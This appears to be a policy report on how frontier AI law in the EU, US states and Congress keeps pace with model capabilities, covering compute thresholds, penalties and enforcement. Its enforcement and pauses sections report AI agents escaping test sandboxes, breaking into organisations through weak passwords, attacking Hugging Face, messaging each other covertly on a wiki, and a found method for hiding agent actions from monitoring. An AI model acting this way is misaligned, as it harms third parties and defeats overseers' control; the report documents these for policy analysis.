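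Europe moved faster when it postponed some of the Act's rules, taking eight months. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI, came out in November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the new law took effect six days before the original deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, and it added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual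 sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. European legislators can evidently work this quickly when they agree on the aim and have a fixed date to meet.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. He objected partly because the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced it in January 2025 but added the duties on frontier developers only in July, after a group of experts convened by Newsom had reported. Those duties went from amendment to signature in under three months. SB 53 also requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, which presumably helped.

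New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators had passed their own frontier bill, SB 315, by the time a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

China was quickest because no legislature had to vote. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and issued a milder final version in July together with six other agencies. The final version exempts developers who don't offer a service to the public, so it mostly doesn't apply to training or internal use. China's statutes take longer. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but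 no draft had reached the national legislature two years later.

### Two years at the pace of the models

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this horizon was doubling roughly every four months, and Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar figure using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success.

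The AI Act took two years to get from entry into force to enforcement against general-purpose models. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. At that rate, if a model could handle a 15-minute task when the Act entered into force, its successor could handle a 16-hour task by the time the Commission could issue fines.

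How much models change in two years depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which gives about eight doublings in two years, or nearly 300-fold growth. The slower trend since 2019, with a doubling time of about 196 days, gives only 13-fold growth, though that is still a large change for a statute to handle.

METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours, and its figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is only a lower bound. In March it had corrected a modelling assumption, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. So nobody can say with much confidence whether the trend held in the last months before enforcement began. Nor does a 64-fold increase in task length make a model 64 times as dangerous. The tasks are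 mostly software work that a computer can score, and neither a company nor a criminal can rely on a model that fails half the time to do important work unsupervised.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month the European duties began to apply, and METR's January 2026 table gave it a time horizon of 214 minutes. Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon at least four times as long. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties were then still more than four months away.

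### Why Congress has passed nothing

American companies build most of the leading models, so Congress's delay matters more than any other legislature's. Its members have found it easier to agree on what they oppose than on what to enact. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but the vote created no federal rules. That December, House Republicans tried and failed to attach a ban on state rules to the annual defence bill, Semafor's *Debatable* reported. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against the state laws on 11 December.

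An executive order can create difficulties for states, but it cannot repeal their laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has consistently argued this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be "impliedly preempted", and his group says the commission also lacks the power to override state laws.

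Pressure has stopped or weakened state AI laws even where the legal authority to override them was doubtful. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that a frontier bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". The bill used California's threshold of 10^26 operations and had cleared a House committee without dissent. It then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 AI Act and replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled. Neither episode produced a federal rule.

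In the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the preemption.

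Fiefia, one of them, said at a panel in Washington on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the four-month trend held, three years would bring nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, responded with the industry's case for one national standard. His clearest example was online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the data they can use to do it, a conflict that hardly affects frontier developers.

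The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

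The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties grow with their size. Every developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation with access to its unredacted records at any time.

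The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. That would limit improvised action like the Commerce Department's against Anthropic in June.

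The bill's main duties would take effect some time after it passed. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the risk plans, and developers would have at least a year to publish their plans, enough time for three doublings on the four-month trend.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, Trahan proposed floor preemption instead. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

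A federal floor would let California respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. But the industry would get much less of what it wanted from a federal law, so it would have less reason to support one. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is stricter overall when, for example, it requires more auditing but less reporting. Some Republicans may still accept a floor. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor in December 2025 that she wanted a national standard that left states free to go further.

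The midterm elections in November gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January expire, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so the bill would need four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

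Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the bill could probably get the 60 votes but not enough to override a veto, unless its sponsors weaken it until it does little. He suggests attaching narrower measures to bills a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the defence budget. He also guesses that only another incident as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a supermajority. If he is right, Congress might pass the law very suddenly after years of inaction, and whoever had a good draft ready would have a great deal of influence over it.

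### How compute thresholds age

A law's definitions start to go out of date as soon as legislators settle them. Compute thresholds show this most clearly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. In 2024, researchers at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A halving time of eight months is close to a threefold fall each year.

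Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the American threshold. If the number of operations needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, just above the European threshold. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer would need about 2.8 × 10^24, well below both thresholds. The requirement would drop below the European threshold after about 25 months in the first case and 15 in the second.

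Companies at the frontier generally stay above a fixed computation threshold, because they spend their efficiency gains on better models and keep using more computation. The threshold stops covering the companies behind them, which reach last year's capabilities with fewer operations. This matters a great deal if the law is meant to keep a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, under supervision for as long as it remains dangerous. It may not matter if the purpose is to watch for new dangers as they first appear.

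Distillation widens the gap between laws and models. Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and another uses its outputs to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^24. Neither California's definition, in the copy published by CounselStack, nor the FRONTIER Act's nearly identical one mentions the computation used to train the larger model, so the smaller one appears to fall far below the threshold. Europe's Recital 111 does count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which closes part of the gap.

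The American definitions include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training. But the definitions leave out the computation a model uses to answer. A developer could let a smaller model attempt a hard problem a thousand times, keep the best attempt and get a result that would otherwise have needed a larger model. Doing this for millions of customers would be expensive, but someone looking for a single software vulnerability might pay for it.

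Thresholds can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and some of their models will be ordinary by then. The FRONTIER Act would address this by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds after reviews at least every two years. It would not let the Under Secretary lower them, even though it would require the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mainly a reason to do so. Another federal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so updates would still depend on the slow legislative process.

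### Which rules last longer

European legislators provided a faster way to update the AI Act's thresholds. Article 51, as reproduced by the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, directs the Commission to amend them by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself under powers the legislators gave it. Parliament or the member states can object within three months, and can extend that period by three more. An update could therefore take effect within a year, whereas the Act itself took more than three. But the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25, two years after the Act entered into force. An agency may have good reasons to leave a threshold unchanged, since companies plan around it and lowering it brings in more developers, who are likely to complain.

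Some legislators would set thresholds in dollars instead. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and, if its operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Regulators can check such figures against a company's accounts, and small firms can be sure they are exempt. But a cost threshold becomes outdated much as a compute threshold does, because better algorithms and cheaper chips both reduce the price of a given capability. Revenue also can't be used to assess a model its developer has not yet sold.

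Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, but the bill would probably not have applied to that breach. It covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

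Codes of practice put technical detail in a document that is easier to revise than a statute. The AI Act states the duties of general-purpose developers broadly, and a code drafted by independent experts explains how a company can meet them. Drafting began in the autumn of 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, which was fast for a legal text. The duties applied about three weeks later, so companies had little time to read it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the Act's duties and can argue for its own way of doing so.

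The most durable rules specify a result and leave the method open. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That standard doesn't depend on how developers train models, so it could apply unchanged to a system built in 2035. But it also gives developers very little guidance, because two competent assessors could disagree about both the risks and the benefits of the same model.

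The bill partly compensates by making assessors responsible for keeping up. An organisation applying for a licence would have to explain how its tests will keep pace with changes in frontier models, and it would lose the licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. It makes sense to give assessors this responsibility because they can replace a test in weeks. But the rule works only if the Under Secretary notices that a method has become obsolete, and an assessor that could lose its licence has a reason not to report it.

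Numbers written into a statute become outdated fastest, especially compute thresholds that only a legislature can lower. Rules triggered by a product's release are also vulnerable, because developers can now do so much with a model before releasing it. Duties to report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers should last much longer, since they depend on what happened and very little on how the model works. General duties of care, such as a duty to keep risk acceptable, should last longest, but they leave the most to be decided later and mean little until a regulator or court finds that a particular company has breached them.

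## How rules are enforced against companies within reach

By early December 2026 the European Commission had not fined any frontier developer under the AI Act, but it was preparing its first cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell their models in Europe, so the Commission can reach them. The cases are difficult because the incidents behind them happened while the companies were testing models, and the Act is much clearer about models on sale.

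### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and draws its enforcement powers from four articles of the Act. Gao (2026) lists these articles in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Under Article 91 the office can demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined just for refusing. Wilson Sonsini warns that inaccurate answers may also lead to a fine. Without this rule companies could stall with little risk, since the office can rarely prove the main offence before it has the documents.

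Article 92 lets the office examine the model itself if the documents do not settle the question, or if the office suspects a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The company must then give the office's staff or outside experts access, including to source code if they need it. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt an examination by alerting the office. The Commission announced the panel's appointment in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Officials may also question company staff, as JURIST notes in *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

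Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may talk to the company first. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Many cases will probably end this way.

Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Act's better-known maximum of 7 per cent applies to banned practices. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

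The Commission doesn't have to follow these steps in order. It could fine a company for a misleading answer without examining a model. OpenAI and Anthropic now face formal proceedings, the opening of which starts an investigation but does not establish a breach.

### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of the most powerful models got additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in Europe, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

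Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the office had sent questions about security to about ten companies with the most advanced models. About 20 others had to answer questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the security questions covered protection against attack, independent testing and monitoring after release.

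By then the office also had several accidents to ask about. OpenAI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's Claude was supposed to be working in a simulation, but a set-up mistake at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave it access to the real internet. Claude got into three organisations, mostly through weak passwords and poorly protected services. KultureGeek, a small French technology site, describes both cases in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

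The distinction may matter legally. The Commission would have to show that each company assessed its risks badly, and a careless set-up is easier to prove than a failure to foresee what an agent would do. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), an account of the Hugging Face breach by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, supports both criticisms. It concludes that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity in its safeguards, and it warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions.

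OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), relying on Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. The Commission wanted details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek gives 24 November as the date of the replies.

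On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission had announced no proceedings by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still preparing them. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

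If the proceedings open on that schedule, they will begin five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is not slow for a regulator applying new powers to an unsettled legal question. But if models' time horizons are still doubling every four months, they will have more than doubled in that time.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development. On a plain reading, that exclusion covers an internal test of an unreleased model, even if the test goes badly wrong. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around a product's arrival on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

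Four members of the European Parliament go further and say that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. One of them, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, so his opinion carries some weight. But the four also object to the Commission's decision to shelve separate AI liability rules, which gives them a reason to stress the gaps in existing law.

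The Commission rejects their claim, though its officials have explained why in different ways. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies over a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. An official quoted by Punto Informatico was more cautious. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has said much the same.

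If the Commission reads the Act as applying only from the moment of escape, officials would struggle to punish a company for careless containment beforehand, which is the conduct they most want to change. A reading that covers the model from the first day of training would let them ask what precautions the company took. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this broader reading in mind, since they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

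The text of the Act partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would add little if the article covered nothing before the sale. A company could reply that Article 55 concerns models already on the market and how they were developed. The exclusion in Article 2 also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that this exception applies when a test reaches another company's servers, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up deliberately to gather data, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

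The companies' argument looks strongest for a model they never release. It is much weaker if the model was already on sale when they tested it, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. The Commission may also have to show an effect in Europe. Hugging Face is an American platform, which is presumably why officials asked about European victims. Only a court can settle these points, and Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

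Even if the Commission wins, some of its powers are of little use here. For example, it can't recall a model that nobody has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He wants regulators to specify which precautions they may require, which might include limiting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Regulators could also check whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the code of practice. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

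The law is also unclear on internal use, which can last much longer than a test. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to any product and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so it can be cited both for and against exempting them. A model that writes much of the code for its successor is arguably essential to the company's next product, but no court has considered the point.

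### What American states require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting by frontier developers. The laws share many definitions and core duties, and GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks lawmakers coordinated them. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

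A large developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to publish or follow its safety framework, misses a required report or makes a materially misleading statement about its risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not let officials take a model off the market. It also protects employees who report dangers, which Brookings expects to bring early warnings from the people closest to the work.

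New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois law adds independent audits of developers' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction requires. The audits will be annual from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. They could correct a weakness in California's law, which leaves a company to write its own rules and, at least at first, to interpret them.

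In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached this level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the model's safety report.

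If a company can clarify an ambiguous promise in the document that accompanies a release, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that the company broke it. An outside auditor could object to vague wording before a release depended on it, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't strengthen a weak one. The advocacy group ARI complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years.

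### What a maximum penalty is worth

Take a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, which comes to about $38,000 a minute.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time the company needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $600 million | 11 days |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York, a repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
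| New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a repeat violation over 30 days | $90 million | 39 hours |

The last row comes from PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The New York bill would fine developers for each day of a violation and require yearly outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out.

These figures show that a single fine under current state law would make no visible difference to such a company's accounts. Whether the company would break the law also depends on what it would gain and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose that ignoring a rule let the company release a model a month early and earn an extra $200 million. If it cared only about money, the European maximum would deter it as long as the chance of having to pay was better than one in three, but a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if it were certain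 to pay.

But most of California's duties would not delay a company that long. Publishing a framework or reporting an accident costs little, and Brookings notes that much of SB 53 turns into law what large companies already claimed to do. A small penalty may be enough where compliance is cheap, but it would be far too small for a rule such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would delay a valuable model. Penalties can also add up, since California counts each violation separately.

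The comparison probably overstates the European fine, because 3 per cent is the maximum and a regulator is unlikely to impose it for a first offence. The threat of losing access to the European market may matter more to the company. If Europe provided a fifth of its sales, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about $670 million in turnover, and customers who had switched to a rival might not come back.

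Several research and civil-society organisations have urged the Commission to use its penalties early. In a letter described by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, they argued that the credibility of the whole system depends on it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The six months end around the beginning of February 2027.

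### What regulators know, and who tells them

A regulator can punish only the violations it finds out about, and it learns what happens inside companies' laboratories mainly from the companies. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

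LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that unclear law may be part of the reason. Developers must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI agent breaks into a server but causes little damage, the break-in may not count as a serious incident, even though a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about it. LawAI wants officials to interpret the duty according to its purpose and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

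The code of practice leaves a similar gap. OpenAI agents spent two months on an abandoned German-language wiki, writing roughly 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI eventually filed a European report, but a Commission spokesman would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the timing is crucial because the Act requires reports without undue delay and the incident happened in the spring.

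American law would have helped less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed so far in the US "wouldn't actually cover these events". His statement is consistent with SB 53, which does not cover a loss of control unless someone is injured.

Accounts differ on how the Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack, but in both the information came from a company. Gao reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. The officials were in a better position to know, though they also had a reason to appear well informed.

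The Commission has tried to find other sources of information. Employees can now report suspected violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, members of the public can complain, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can report its developer. Whistleblowers seem the most promising source for accidents in testing, since customers and the public never see the models involved.

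The AI Office needs staff who can understand the information it receives. It employs around 125 people, The New Indian Express reports, and they also enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Benifei says staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks. Virkkunen says advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that the work takes a high level of expertise and enough time. The Scientific Panel gives the office access to outside experts, but they only advise it.

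The staff also need access to the models. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Article 92 obliges a company to open its model to European inspectors, but an American company can't easily comply if its own government forbids it, so the Commission's strongest investigative power depends partly on the US government.

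The US government can also put pressure on the EU over enforcement. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The pressure did not stop the Google fine, so it doesn't rule out fines on AI companies, but it may make officials prefer a settlement or wait for a case with easily identifiable European victims.

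National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on other AI systems, including high-risk ones, are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, Gao reports, citing the European Parliament's research service. The Commission warns in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that enforcement will depend on member states appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources. The delay has little effect on frontier developers, whom the AI Office supervises directly, but matters more for the businesses that use their models.

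### Enforcement without fines

The Commission's defenders can reply that a regulator may change what companies do long before it fines them. Regnier says the rules are already working because they have forced developers to give information to regulators. A company that has to explain its containment measures in writing must first find out what they are, and it knows that a careless answer will look very bad if an accident follows. Along with its questions, the AI Office sent companies guidance on how to arrange external evaluations, so they also learned what it expected of them.

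Publicity can add to the pressure. Anthropic is now a listed company, and its investors have reason to worry about an investigation that might restrict its sales in Europe. Business customers who give AI agents access to their systems will want to know how agents got into other people's systems. For companies as large as these, losing a few important customers could easily cost more than any penalty an American state can impose.

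Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, says requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Regnier declined to detail what companies had disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers were useful or led to any changes. Public embarrassment has had a more visible effect. After outside researchers exposed the German wiki, OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks. But Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they said anything, and the reputational damage began only when outsiders discovered it.

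## Whether laws have slowed frontier development

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their work in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. A government ordered only one of the seven main interruptions, using export controls rather than an AI law.

### What stopped, and for how long

| What stopped or slipped | Dates | Trigger | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July (19 days) | Official fears about a security flaw | Yes |
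| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face | No |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | No |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Claude's break-ins during tests | No |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October (11 days) | A research model reached the internet | No |
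| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted 28 September | Concerns among OpenAI's researchers | No |
| First stage of training Anthropic's next model | November to January (at least six weeks) | Precaution | No |

OpenAI first responded to the July attack by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's better attempts at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs had continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some small experimental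 runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI had meanwhile delayed Astra, which was not involved in the attack but seemed likely to be very good at hacking. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The September pause began after a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve that decision. In a separate review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents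 to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During its summer slowdown in training, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers safeguards work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before going back to its old job. That condition is stricter than a fixed number of weeks because a team can't meet it just by waiting.

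No particular incident prompted the November delay. Amodei told investors and the public that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is using the time to build computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. It is also continuing research on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

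### The June suspension

On Friday 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The Commerce Department relied on national security export controls, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so these controls can also affect people living in the United States, such as foreign students.

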